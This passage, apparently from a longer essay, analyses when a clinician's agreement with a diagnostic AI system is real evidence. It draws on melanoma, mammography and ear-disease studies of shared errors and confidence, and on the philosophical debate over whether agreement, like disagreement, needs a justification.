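Two studies of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, make it possible to measure the overlap. Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, asked 12 dermatologists to tell melanomas from nevi (harmless moles) in 100 images each. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, ran a larger study with the same task, and *Reply to* gives the counts for 109 of the clinicians. In both studies the clinicians first diagnosed the images without help. The last column of the table shows how often the clinician and the AI would both be wrong if their errors were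 independent.

| Clinicians | Agreed with the system | Agreed diagnosis was right | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maron and colleagues, all 12 | 63% | 87% | 8% | 6% |
| Chanda and colleagues, all 109 | 67% | 85% | 10% | 7% |
| The 15 most accurate of the 109 | 81% | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| The 20 least accurate of the 109 | 53% | 72% | 15% | 13% |

The overlap in errors in the 2020 study is small enough to be due to chance. The larger study had 150 shared errors, when about 100 would be expected if the errors were independent. *Reply to* describes the clinicians' and the system's correctness as independent because the clinicians answered first, but that only rules out the system's influence on the clinicians, and both can still make errors on the same difficult lesions.

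The last two rows suggest that agreement with the system should mean different things to different clinicians. When one of the least accurate clinicians agreed with the system, the diagnosis was wrong more than a quarter of the time. The most accurate clinicians made few errors, but the system made half of the same errors (13 of 26), perhaps because good clinicians err mostly on hard lesions. The numbers are small, and the researchers identified the best clinicians by their results on the same images.

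### Seeing the system's output first

The calculations so far assume that the doctor makes up her mind before she sees the output. Suppose instead that she sees it first, adopts it unchecked for half her patients, and judges the other half independently. She and the system now agree on 86% of patients, and the agreed diagnosis is right 89% of the time instead of 96%. If she adopted every output, her agreement would add nothing, because the agreed diagnosis would be right 85% of the time, the same as the system alone.

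The doctor who adopts half the outputs is more accurate than she was alone (82.5% against 80%). Seeing the output first can therefore improve her diagnoses while making her agreement with the system less informative, both to her and to any colleague who reads about it in the notes. *From Tool to Teammate* found little difference in accuracy between the two orders, but that does not show that the order is unimportant for confirmation.

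Wrong AI outputs can often mislead clinicians. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms shown with an AI rating that was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

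Physicians would sometimes agree with a wrong output even if they never saw it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, compared consultations in which physicians could see the software's diagnosis with consultations in which it ran hidden in the background. When the software's diagnosis was wrong and hidden, physicians made the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). When it was wrong and displayed, they did so in 29 of 51 (57%). The difference could be due to chance. But the overlap was large even when the diagnosis was hidden, which suggests that shared errors would remain a problem even if physicians never deferred to the software.

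Second reading therefore only partly protects the value of agreement, but it may not slow clinicians down. Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders in a radiology experiment and were surprised to find that asking for a provisional decision before showing the AI's output did not make the task take longer.

### What an explanation could add

Suppose the doctor puts the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 4 (20%) before she looks at the man's X-ray. Suppose also that a shadow like his is eight times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. Once she sees the shadow, the odds are 2 to 1 (67%). Then she finds that the system agrees.

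If the system relied on his high CRP, and a CRP that high is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, the odds should rise to 8 to 1 (89%). If it relied on the shadow, the odds should stay close to 2 to 1 (67%), because she has already counted the shadow. If she counts it again, she will reach 16 to 1 and be 94% sure when the evidence justifies only 67%. An explanation could help her by showing which finding the system used, and therefore which calculation applies.

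A second look at the same shadow still gives some protection against slips of attention, such as mistaking a fold of skin for a shadow in the lung, but none when an old scar looks like pneumonia to everyone.

Economists call this double counting correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of it, in which the human and the AI each draw on part of a common pool of information. The benefit of the AI's advice is the value of what it adds to the human's knowledge, minus the loss from combining the two badly. In the model, when the human's and the AI's information overlaps only a little, people gain from the advice even if they double count. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse than they would be without it, and only a sufficiently capable one helps. With a large overlap, letting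 either the human or the AI decide alone is always better than combining them.

In the model, the overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves, if the AI keeps drawing from the same pool. If this is also true in hospitals, a more accurate version of the same X-ray software won't reduce the overlap much, but software that also uses blood tests might.

There is some evidence that radiologists double count information they share with an AI system. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that, in their analysis, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also neglected how far the predictions depended on information they already had. When a doctor and the system agree, giving the system too little weight leaves her less confident than she should be, while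 double counting leaves her more confident, so we can't predict from these results alone whether she will end up too confident.

Even a faithful explanation may not be specific enough to prevent double counting. A heat map over the shadow shows where the system found its evidence but not what it found there. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted part of a mole will assume that the system used that feature, though she can't be sure. Even when the clinician and the system rely on different evidence, their errors may not be independent. A patient with heart failure and a urinary infection could have both a shadow on the X-ray and a high CRP without having pneumonia.

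### What happens to clinicians' confidence

A clinician is well calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right. When she and the system agree on a diagnosis, she should be about 96% sure of it in the first example and about 88% sure in the second. The experiments suggest that clinicians do become more confident after the system agrees with them, including when both are wrong.

In the second part of their study, Maron and colleagues showed the dermatologists the same images again, along with their own earlier answers, the system's answers and its confidence in those answers, but no explanations. The dermatologists changed their minds in 43% of the cases where they and the system had disagreed, and practically never where they had agreed. They kept 99% of the errors they shared with the system.

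The dermatologists' average confidence rose from 67% to 79% when the automated diagnosis agreed with theirs and fell from 62% to 44% when it disagreed. Some rise was justified, because agreed diagnoses were right 87% of the time, compared with 65% for the dermatologists' diagnoses overall. Confidence also rose more when both were right (from 67.9% to 80.3%) than when both were wrong (from 62.3% to 69.8%), so it became a slightly better guide to whether an agreed diagnosis was correct.

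The system's confidence averaged 74.5% when it and the dermatologist were both right and only 35.8% when both were wrong. So the dermatologists often had a warning on screen when they shared an error with the system, but they still became surer of those errors and kept nearly all of them. The study was small, with 12 dermatologists, who all co-authored the paper, and about seven shared errors each. Their ratings on a scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain" can't be read as probabilities, so the study can't show whether they were overconfident.

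Confidence doesn't always rise where it would be most useful. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, the pilot study of general practitioners and skin lesions, the 12.7-point rise in confidence after correct advice came in the easy cases. In the uncertain ones, correct advice raised the share of correct diagnoses from 37.5% to 54%, but confidence by only 1.5 points. (The 5.7-point rise after wrong advice was not statistically significant.)

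The largest recent study to track confidence is *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026). Ten radiology residents read mammograms and rated each breast on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 means normal and 5 means cancer is very likely. Four weeks later, they reassessed the same images with access to a commercial AI system's output and their own earlier ratings. This gave 2,230 pairs of readings.

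The residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of the readings but their classification in only 9.7%. When confidence changed, it went up 87% of the time. The share of readings with one of the two highest confidence scores rose from 70% to 81%, while exact agreement with a panel of two experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. However, the residents identified 82.3% of the breasts that the experts rated 4 or 5, up from 72.0%.

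In 325 readings, the residents changed only their confidence. They attributed 271 of these changes (83%) to trusting the AI over their initial judgement and 18 to a finding they had overlooked. Cîrlig and colleagues suggest that such changes may reflect passive reassurance. But the 83% is hard to interpret, because the residents had to choose between these two reasons and "other/unclear", with no option for "the AI agreed with me".

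More importantly, the study had no control arm in which residents read the images a second time without AI. People may well feel surer the second time they look at an image, especially with their first answer in front of them, so the rise in confidence can't all be attributed to the AI. The expert panel is also not the same as a biopsy. The study does show fairly clearly that counting only changed diagnoses would miss much of what happens when residents reassess images with AI, because their confidence changed about twice as often as their diagnoses.

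### Correct diagnoses lost after agreement

In Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis even when it matched the system's prediction. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images of eardrums, then diagnosed them again three months later with the output of a system that was right 95% of the time. They corrected 384 errors, but got 46 diagnoses wrong that they had first got right. In 33 of those 46 cases, the first diagnosis had matched the system's prediction.

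Clinicians were more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis when it conflicted with the system's than when it matched. The published counts imply that at least 785 of the 833 initially correct diagnoses matched the system's, and clinicians abandoned about 4% of these. At most 48 conflicted, and clinicians abandoned 13 of those, or at least 27%. More correct diagnoses were lost after agreement than after disagreement because the system was so accurate that most correct diagnoses matched it.

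Yi and colleagues think the 33 losses probably come from ordinary variation in how a clinician reads the same image months apart, and not from the system. They may well be right, since the output showed no heat map, probability or other explanation that could have raised a doubt. But the study cannot settle the question, because nobody read the images a second time without the system.

The same doubt applies to the larger melanoma study, where the lost correct diagnoses reported earlier from *Reply to* occurred. Clinicians gave up 58 of the 853 correct diagnoses they had shared with the system and corrected 19 of the 150 shared errors, so their accuracy in these cases fell from 85% to 81%. The researchers suspected that the explanations caused the drop, but at least two weeks passed between readings, and random changes of mind would also lower accuracy when most of the diagnoses are right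 to begin with.

### Explanations, confidence and trust in melanoma diagnosis

Chanda and colleagues designed their explanations to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. The system looked for features that dermatologists use, such as thick branching lines or grey patterns, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. It then named the features and outlined them on the image. The clinicians diagnosed the lesions first on their own, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation.

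The automated diagnosis alone raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, but that gain could easily be chance. Confidence and trust rose significantly with the explanation, by a reported 12% and 18%. These percentages exaggerate the effect, apparently because they average the percentage change for each image. Judging by the published averages, confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0 on a ten-point scale. Every clinician saw the explanations last, so practice may account for part of the rise.

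Clinicians agreed with the system slightly more often when they saw explanations (79.5%, up from 77.1%). When the system was wrong, they agreed with it 67.9% of the time with explanations and 63% without, which is not a significant difference. So the explanations made clinicians more confident without clearly making them more accurate or better at spotting the system's errors. That might be an improvement if they had been underconfident before, but average scores can't show whether they were.

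Chanda and colleagues also compared the features each clinician had chosen when working alone with the ones the system named. When the clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the system more if its reasons overlapped with theirs, although the correlation was weak (0.23). When both diagnosed a nevus, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.1). The system's usual reason for diagnosing a nevus was that the lesion was a "melanoma simulator", a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma, and many clinicians did not accept this.

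Clinicians' greater trust in the system when its reasons overlap with their own, as in the melanoma cases, is partly justified, even though shared reasons make agreement weaker evidence. The overlap suggests that the system is basing its diagnosis on the lesion rather than on a ruler or pen mark beside it, which is a good reason to take the diagnosis more seriously. But the clinician makes a mistake if she also counts the shared features as new evidence.

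A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result for accuracy. It gave 76 dermatologists 16 images each, first with the system's diagnosis and later with an explanation as well, always in that order, as in the first study. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The system was more accurate than the one in the first study and showed only the explanation it was most confident in. The researchers think the long lists in the first study may have confused people.

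The dermatologists' eyes fixated on the screen fewer times when they agreed with the system than when they disagreed: 14.2 times against 19.6 without explanations, and 16.7 against 22.7 with them. The researchers suggest that agreement works as validation, so dermatologists feel less need to look again. If so, errors that the dermatologist and the system share get the least scrutiny. However, lesions that are hard to diagnose probably cause both more disagreement and more looking, and the dermatologists gave no initial diagnosis in these sessions, so the study can't separate the effect of agreement from that of difficulty. The dermatologists may have looked more often with explanations just because they were reading them.

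### When more confidence helps the patient

A change in confidence affects a patient only if the clinician does something different because of it. If the doctor would give the man antibiotics whether she was 80% or 96% sure of pneumonia, the system's agreement doesn't change that decision. It may affect her next decision, such as whether to order a CT scan to check for a blood clot in his lung.

According to *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners in England should urgently refer a patient for suspected skin cancer if the probability of cancer is 3% or more. Only 6.5% of the half a million patients referred in 2019/20 had melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, so many people wait anxiously without having either cancer.

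Suppose a general practitioner is 90% sure that a mole is benign, and the system agrees. If their errors are independent, as in the first example, agreement multiplies her odds of being right by 5.7. The probability of cancer falls from 10% to 1.9%, and she can spare the patient a referral. If their errors overlap, as in the second example, the probability falls only to 5.6%, and she should still refer. If she assumes independence when the errors overlap, she will send home patients who should have seen a specialist. An explanation that made her more confident without showing her anything new about the mole or the system would make the same mistake more likely. Written rationales can also raise confidence.

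A hospital can use the same odds to weigh dropping a confirmatory test whenever doctor and system agree. If the test is always right, dropping it would spare about 23 patients a needless test for every wrong diagnosis let through when errors are independent, and between seven and eight when errors overlap. That could be a good tradeoff if the test is an invasive biopsy and the missed condition is mild, but a terrible one if the test is a quick scan and the missed condition is a clot.

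Speed raises the same trade-off. A doctor who is rightly sure of pneumonia can start treatment without waiting for more results, which may matter a great deal to a sick 67-year-old. If she is wrong, treatment for the real illness starts later. A colleague on the next shift who reads that she and the system both diagnosed pneumonia also has less reason to reassess the patient from the beginning. *AI and XAI second opinion*, a 2024 paper on false confirmation, describes such errors as "exceedingly difficult to detect".

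## Whether agreement with a machine needs a justification

Colleagues expect a doctor who rejects their diagnosis to say why. Medical ethicists disagree about whether she also owes a justification when she agrees with a diagnostic system. If she doesn't, then when she and the system both diagnose pneumonia, she can start treatment without opening the heat map that explains the system's diagnosis, and explanations are useful only for settling disagreements.

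### The rule of disagreement

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) defend this view for cases where the doctor has made her own diagnosis first. Their argument starts with two human doctors.

Suppose the doctor asks a colleague to assess the same patient. If he also diagnoses pneumonia, Kempt and Nagel write that she has "no reason to assume they could be mistaken", even if both are wrong. If he diagnoses heart failure, she has to justify her decision, even if she keeps her own diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel base this on the equal-weight view from the philosophy of disagreement, which holds that when two equally competent people judge the same evidence, their opinions count equally, so each should become less confident on learning that the other disagrees.

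The two doctors can then exchange reasons. She might mention the high CRP, and he might mention the enlarged heart. One of them concedes, or they decide they need a CT scan. On this account, they are experts because they can give reasons that other experts can challenge.

A diagnostic system can't take part in such an exchange. Kempt and Nagel considered explanation methods such as LIME, which, like SHAP, lists the findings that most influenced an output. They granted that these findings come fairly close to reasons. But the system has learned correlations, and the doctor has to supply the medical meaning from her own assumptions. A red patch over the lower right lung becomes a reason to diagnose pneumonia only once she decides it covers an infection. She also can't persuade the system of anything. If she could adjust its settings until the output looked sensible to her, the system would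 no longer be a check on her judgement.

This premise is somewhat dated. A language model can write a rationale and revise it when the doctor objects, which looks much more like an exchange of reasons than anything an image classifier did in 2021. However, the stated reasons may not be what produced the diagnosis, and a model that revised its answer after every objection would be no better as a check than one whose settings the doctor could adjust.

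Kempt and Nagel derive the rule of disagreement from these premises. Under this rule, a physician must get a second opinion from another physician if the system's diagnosis contradicts her initial one, but she needs to do nothing more if the two match. In their short public version, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, they write that physicians whose diagnosis the system confirms "can be assured that their diagnosis has been checked".

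Kempt and Nagel argue that a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system may not simply accept its diagnosis, even if the system is certified and has an excellent record. They compare the system to a colleague whom a physician asks for a second opinion because he is usually right. He gives a different diagnosis from hers, then dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think she may not just adopt his diagnosis, however good his record was, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. In their view, a diagnostic system can never take responsibility for its diagnoses.

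On this view, the system's diagnosis can confirm the doctor's without an explanation. In the pneumonia case, the doctor need not look at the heat map, because she may proceed in the same way whether it is centred on the lung or on the marker in the corner of the image.

The rule does not specify exactly when a system's output confirms a diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel require another physician when the system "contradicts" the initial diagnosis, but elsewhere only when it deviates "too far", and they expect a confirming output to have a sufficiently high confidence level. A hospital would have to decide whether a 55% probability of pneumonia confirms the doctor's diagnosis.

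The rule also gives busy doctors a reason to agree, because disagreeing with the system means finding a colleague instead of seeing the next patient. Kempt and Nagel foresee that some physicians will look at the system's diagnosis first and then work backwards to a matching one of their own. To prevent this, they suggest appealing to professional ethics and having the system respond only after the physician has entered a diagnosis. The second measure seems more dependable, provided that the doctor can't edit her entry afterwards.

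### What the rule catches and what it misses

The table shows how well the rule might work for 100 patients seen by the doctor and system from the earlier calculations. The doctor is right 80% of the time and the system 85%. In the second row, both are wrong about the same 10 patients.

| | Patients a second physician sees | Doctor's errors among them | Doctor's errors nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
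| Errors independent | 29 | 17 | 3 |
| Errors overlap | 15 | 10 | 10 |

Under the rule, the second physician sees 29 patients and 17 of the doctor's 20 errors. If the hospital picked 29 patients at random instead, he would see about six. Even when errors overlap, he sees 10 errors among 15 patients, compared with three among 15 picked at random. This is a good practical argument for the rule, because it uses colleagues' time where it does most good.

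A doctor can have reason to suspect an error even when the system agrees with her, and this argument doesn't assume otherwise. In the second row, half of her errors occur when they agree, and she can't tell which patients those errors involve.

Whether the rule saves time depends on what the hospital did before. A breast-screening programme that already has two physicians read every mammogram could drop 71 or 85 of every 100 second readings. A clinic where doctors usually work alone would have to add a second physician for 29 or 15 of every 100 patients.

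### The case for a symmetrical burden

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, accept that a doctor can't exchange reasons with an opaque system, but they maintain that she still needs to justify herself when it agrees with her.

They first point out that asking for a second opinion already calls for justification. The doctor should be able to say why she was unsure, why she chose this colleague and what she learned from him, and his agreement makes none of this easier. The point has less force in a hospital where software reads every X-ray automatically, because the doctor didn't choose to ask and may not have been unsure.

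Their more important argument is that two physicians who reach the same diagnosis may not really agree, since they may have had different reasons, used different rules of thumb, or matched by coincidence. Jongsma and Sand concede that agreement may justify more confidence in general, but they argue that each case still needs its own justification, because nobody can tell whether the agreement is real without knowing the reasons on both sides. Colleagues learn how good each other's judgement is by exchanging reasons, and they have to keep doing so because even an expert can be wrong about a particular patient.

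Suppose the colleague who died had left a note with the diagnosis "pneumonia", the same as the doctor's own. Kempt and Nagel would presumably let her treat the note as confirmation. But she doesn't know whether he compared the X-ray with last year's and ruled out an old scar, glanced at the shadow for two seconds, or picked up the wrong patient's file. Whichever of these is most likely, the note should probably make her a little more confident. How much more depends on what he did, which she can't find out.

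Agreement between a doctor and a machine can be good even when their reasons differ. It is worth more when they relied on separate evidence, but the doctor has to know that the evidence was separate.

Kempt and Nagel could defend their asymmetry differently, by arguing that a doctor owes her patient reasons for the diagnosis. When the system agrees with her, she can still give her original reasons: the fever, the cough and the shadow. But if it disagrees and she adopts its diagnosis instead, she may have none to give.

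That difference is real, but it only covers a doctor who would have acted the same way without the system. If she tells the man that she is now sure, or cancels a CT scan, because the system agreed, she is using the agreement itself as a reason. Jongsma and Sand hold that physicians who want to avoid naive confirmation must justify treating the output as a confirmation at all. That demand seems right here, and the doctor needs to justify any extra confidence she takes from the agreement.

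### A third opinion every time

If doctors have the same burden to justify agreeing with a system as disagreeing with it, and an opaque system prevents them from doing either, then the reasoning behind the rule of disagreement calls for another physician in every case. Jongsma and Sand draw this conclusion and point out that the expected efficiency gains would disappear. Diagnosis would take longer than before, because each patient would need two physicians and the software.

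*AI and XAI second opinion* presents them as arguing for a second human opinion whatever the AI's output. They do say that the rule of disagreement leads to this requirement, but they treat the burden it would impose as a possible reason to reject the rule. They prefer other remedies, such as systems that doctors can understand well enough to compare the systems' evidence with their own reasons. They also want doctors to learn to watch for declining accuracy and poor-quality data. The first remedy supports using explanations to confirm decisions, but a review by Rosenbacke (2025) found that clinicians trusted explainable systems more and that explanations could also make them rely on the systems too much.

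Agreement and disagreement with a system may both need justification, but that doesn't mean a doctor should get a third opinion every time. On a yes-or-no question, only disagreement proves that the doctor or the system is wrong, so it calls for more work than agreement does. There are also easier checks than calling another physician, such as looking at the heat map or finding out whether the system received last year's X-ray.

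A hospital could also have a second physician review a random tenth of the agreed cases. In the example with overlapping errors, the reviewer would see eight or nine cases per 100 patients, and on average one of them would be misdiagnosed. The reviewer wouldn't catch many errors, but after a few thousand patients the hospital would know how often agreed diagnoses are wrong.

*AI and XAI second opinion* treats the frequency of false confirmation as the central question in the dispute. The more common false confirmation is, the more errors the rule of disagreement lets through. In the two melanoma studies described earlier, the clinicians and the AI were both wrong in 8% and 10% of cases, and the rule would not have sent any of those cases to a second physician. The studies used test images, though, which may have been harder to diagnose than the moles dermatologists ordinarily see.

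But we can't settle the matter by frequency alone. Another physician helps only if he would notice what the doctor and the system both missed. If an old scar looks like pneumonia to everyone, a third reader will probably call it pneumonia too, and last year's X-ray would be more useful. *AI and XAI second opinion* proposes having physicians decide before they consult the AI, reminding them that the AI may be wrong even when it agrees with them, and having them examine its explanations critically.

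### Whether second opinions are exchanges of reasons

Both sides of this debate assume that physicians who give each other second opinions discuss their reasons, but it isn't clear how often they do. In a typical double-reading programme for breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram separately and discuss it only if their readings differ, so when they agree, nobody asks for their reasons.

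Patients often want a verdict too. According to *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, a review of surveys, between 49% and 81% of cancer patients who sought a second opinion wanted confirmation or reassurance about their diagnosis or treatment plan, which was the most common motive. Wanting a verdict doesn't rule out wanting reasons, and many patients also sought further information.

*Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* is an interview study about melanoma detection. Some highly experienced clinicians in the study used AI for a second opinion in the few cases where they remained unsure, and compared this to asking a colleague. They differed on whether that colleague was more expert than they were, equally expert or less expert. The equal-weight view does not directly apply to clinicians who see the AI as more or less expert than themselves.

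If human second opinions often come without reasons, a diagnostic system that gives only a verdict is less unusual than Kempt and Nagel suggest. They could reply that their account describes how physicians ought to behave, so careless practice doesn't refute it. They could also reply that a doctor can always ask a colleague why he agrees, even if she usually doesn't, and that this possibility alone may make him more careful.

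The second answer helps Jongsma and Sand at least as much. If a colleague's agreement is valuable partly because the doctor could question it, then a system's agreement is worth less when she can't question it. An explanation can give her some of what she would get from questioning the colleague.

Kempt and Nagel also discuss a simpler view, on which a second opinion is just another piece of evidence, whoever or whatever provides it. They reject it because physicians treat second opinions as the judgements of equals. But the simpler view fits rather well for a system that nobody regards as an equal. The doctor would then treat the system's agreement or disagreement like a laboratory result and ask how much it should change her confidence.

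Patients may also want a say in whether anyone reviews their diagnosis. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) argues that patients should have a right to a second opinion, which need not come from a physician, when AI has supported their diagnosis or treatment plan. If patients decide when to use this right, they can use it even when the doctor and the system agree.

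### Meaningful disagreement, and agreement that means something

In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) give explanations a larger role than the rule of disagreement does. They use the examples of three breast-cancer patients to distinguish the ways a physician and a system can conflict.

For one patient, the physician mistakenly copies down the wrong treatment history and plans treatment as if the patient had never had cancer, which conflicts with the system's output that correctly reflects her earlier treatment. For another patient, the system malfunctions, misreading the images and outputting late-stage cancer for someone who feels perfectly well. For the last patient, the physician finds no cancer and the system outputs early cancer, but the physician can see how the evidence might support either answer.

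Only this last conflict is a meaningful disagreement. Kempt and colleagues require that the physician can understand how the system reached its diagnosis, at least well enough to see it as a reasonable assessment of the evidence. She keeps the final decision, including what they call the "prerogative to be wrong", but she may not dismiss a reasonable diagnosis without giving reasons.

They don't apply the test to agreement, but it is easy to do so. Suppose the doctor and the system both diagnose pneumonia. She may have mistaken an old scar for an infection, or the system may have relied on a marker showing that the X-ray came from a portable machine. She can learn much about the patient from their agreement only if both assessed the evidence sensibly.

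Kempt and colleagues compare a system without intelligible grounds to a parrot that repeats what someone has trained it to say. Nobody can properly disagree with a parrot, and by the same reasoning, it is hard to see why a doctor should feel reassured when one repeats her diagnosis.

They also suggest that agreement affects blame. If a physician and a system agree on a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and no mistake or malfunction influenced it, the physician may deserve less blame, although she remains responsible. They compare two physicians who misdiagnose a patient, only one of whom consulted a system. It seems fair to blame that physician less, because she took an extra precaution.

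That is plausible if she consulted the system to find out whether she was right, but much less so if she did it to protect herself from blame. A physician who knows that a system nearly always repeats her own errors doesn't really protect her patient by consulting it, so consulting it shouldn't reduce her blame. She needs some reason to think its agreement is informative, which is close to what Jongsma and Sand ask of her.

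### Whether a good track record is enough

The comparison with a parrot leaves out the possibility of a good track record. If a parrot had said "pneumonia" for thousands of patients and been right 85% of the time, a clinician would be foolish to ignore it, even though it could never explain its answers.

Reliabilism, a philosophical theory, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. A doctor believes a CRP result of 140 without asking the laboratory to explain it, because the test is dependable. In 2021 Durán and Jongsma applied the idea to opaque medical AI. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe that proposal as a way to use signs of a system's reliability to judge whether someone is justified in believing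 its output, without trying to see inside the system.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) develop the theory further in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They hold that someone is justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. As evidence of reliability, they count not only the system's past accuracy but also whether its task and inputs make medical sense, and whether the hospital trains its staff, monitors errors and controls updates.

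They then apply the same test to the doctor and the system together. A patient is justified in believing their joint diagnosis if the whole procedure, including how the doctor consults the system, is reliable. One important sign of this is complementarity, which means that the two make fewer errors together than either makes alone. With $E$ for the number of errors,

$$E_{\text{together}} < \min\left(E_{\text{doctor}},\, E_{\text{system}}\right).$$

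The invented doctor from the discussion of reliance measures made 22 errors per 100 patients alone, and the system made 17. With the system's help she also made 17, so the hospital could have done as well with the system alone. With the better explanation she made 11, and only this result is complementarity, because the doctor and the system together made fewer errors than either did alone. Ferrario and colleagues treat complementarity as evidence of reliability, but as neither necessary nor sufficient for it. It isn't necessary because patients could rely on a doctor who followed a system that never made an error, even though she couldn't improve on it.

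Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition tool that both compare recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. The examiner and the tool usually agree, so combining their results improves accuracy only slightly. The researchers think a court may still rely on the results, because the laboratory uses the tool only under conditions where it has been validated, tests its examiners' proficiency and has colleagues review their work. None of these safeguards explains a particular result. The researchers also advise designers not to rely mainly on explanations or displays of confidence, because these don't reliably improve joint performance.

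Kempt and Nagel think a track record isn't enough in the case of the man with the cough, at least when doctor and system disagree. They call it a "global argument" that doesn't apply to a specific disagreement. Reliabilists can answer that we accept such arguments all the time. The doctor believes this man's CRP result because the test is generally accurate, and her belief can be justified even if it turns out to be wrong.

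The harder problem is deciding which track record applies to him. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Suppose that the system is right for 90% of patients X-rayed in the radiology department, but only 65% of those X-rayed with the portable machine. If a fifth of patients have portable X-rays, its overall accuracy is still

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 65\% = 85\%.$$

If the doctor is right 80% of the time and her errors are independent of the system's, the system's overall accuracy implies that she should be 96% sure when it agrees with her. For a man whose X-ray was taken with a portable machine, she should be 88% sure, because the system is less accurate for patients like him than it is overall.

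A faithful heat map centred on the marker could show a doctor that the system's overall record is a poor guide to this case. So even a reliabilist can use explanations as evidence of whether a case belongs to a group in which the system does well. A hospital could find the same weakness by auditing portable X-rays separately, and Ferrario and colleagues include subgroup results among their signs of reliability. But auditors check only the groups they have thought of, while a doctor might notice the marker on the first heat map she opens.

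Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that critics doubt whether anyone can diagnose a system's failures from the outside. They reply that monitoring the system, escalating difficult cases and controlling updates make failures detectable over time. This reply is reasonable for a hospital but less helpful to a doctor treating a single patient, since monitoring may reveal the failure only after she has treated him.

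The system's accuracy doesn't show how often it makes the same errors as the doctor. To justify extra confidence when the system agrees with her, she would need to know how often their shared diagnoses turned out to be right, preferably for patients like this one. Hospitals could measure this if they stored the doctor's initial diagnosis, the system's output and the eventual outcome. She would then know roughly how far to rely on agreement, even without an explanation.

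Kempt and Nagel come close to this position. They write that under their rule, physicians and patients don't have to trust the system but can expect it to be reliable, like any other tool. They therefore accept a track record as support for a diagnosis the physician has reached by her own reasoning, but not as grounds for overriding it. This is defensible, but it means that the case for doing nothing further when the physician and the system agree depends on data about shared errors, which Kempt and Nagel don't provide.

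### A case with more than two answers

Pozzi and colleagues use a case of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, to argue that it is too simple to assume a diagnosis is either right or wrong, as most contributors to the debate have so far.

A 75-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has previously bled from the gut. A CT scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. Untreated pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients, but clots this small may not always need treatment, and blood thinners could cause serious bleeding.

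In an imaginary case, a system called PE-TER recommends a full course of blood thinners. It has performed about as well as clinicians for over five years. Dr Parker prefers to give no drugs and watch the patient closely. She has seen that the patient is stable and has heard about their earlier bad experience with blood thinners.

Pozzi and colleagues reject three general policies for such cases. If Dr Parker deferred to PE-TER, she would ignore what she has learned from the patient. If she simply overruled it, she would lose whatever its recommendation could add. If she called in another physician, that physician might take too long to arrive and might suggest yet another treatment. Pozzi and colleagues would rather she reconsidered her initial proposal in light of the recommendation. She might then choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor PE-TER had proposed at first.

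They also object to the assumption that agreement is unproblematic. They argue that the rule of disagreement uses the system as a "confirmation machine" that needs explaining only when the physician disagrees with it. Since nobody knows in advance who is right, they consider it unwarranted to require explanations only for disagreements. This argument goes too far for yes-or-no diagnoses, where a disagreement means that either the physician or the system is wrong. It is more convincing for treatment decisions, where two different recommendations can both be reasonable.

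They spend only a paragraph on agreement, but much of their analysis of disagreement also applies to it. They point out that a physician and a system can differ over which evidence to use, how much weight to give it and which outcomes matter most. The two can differ in all of these ways and still make the same recommendation.

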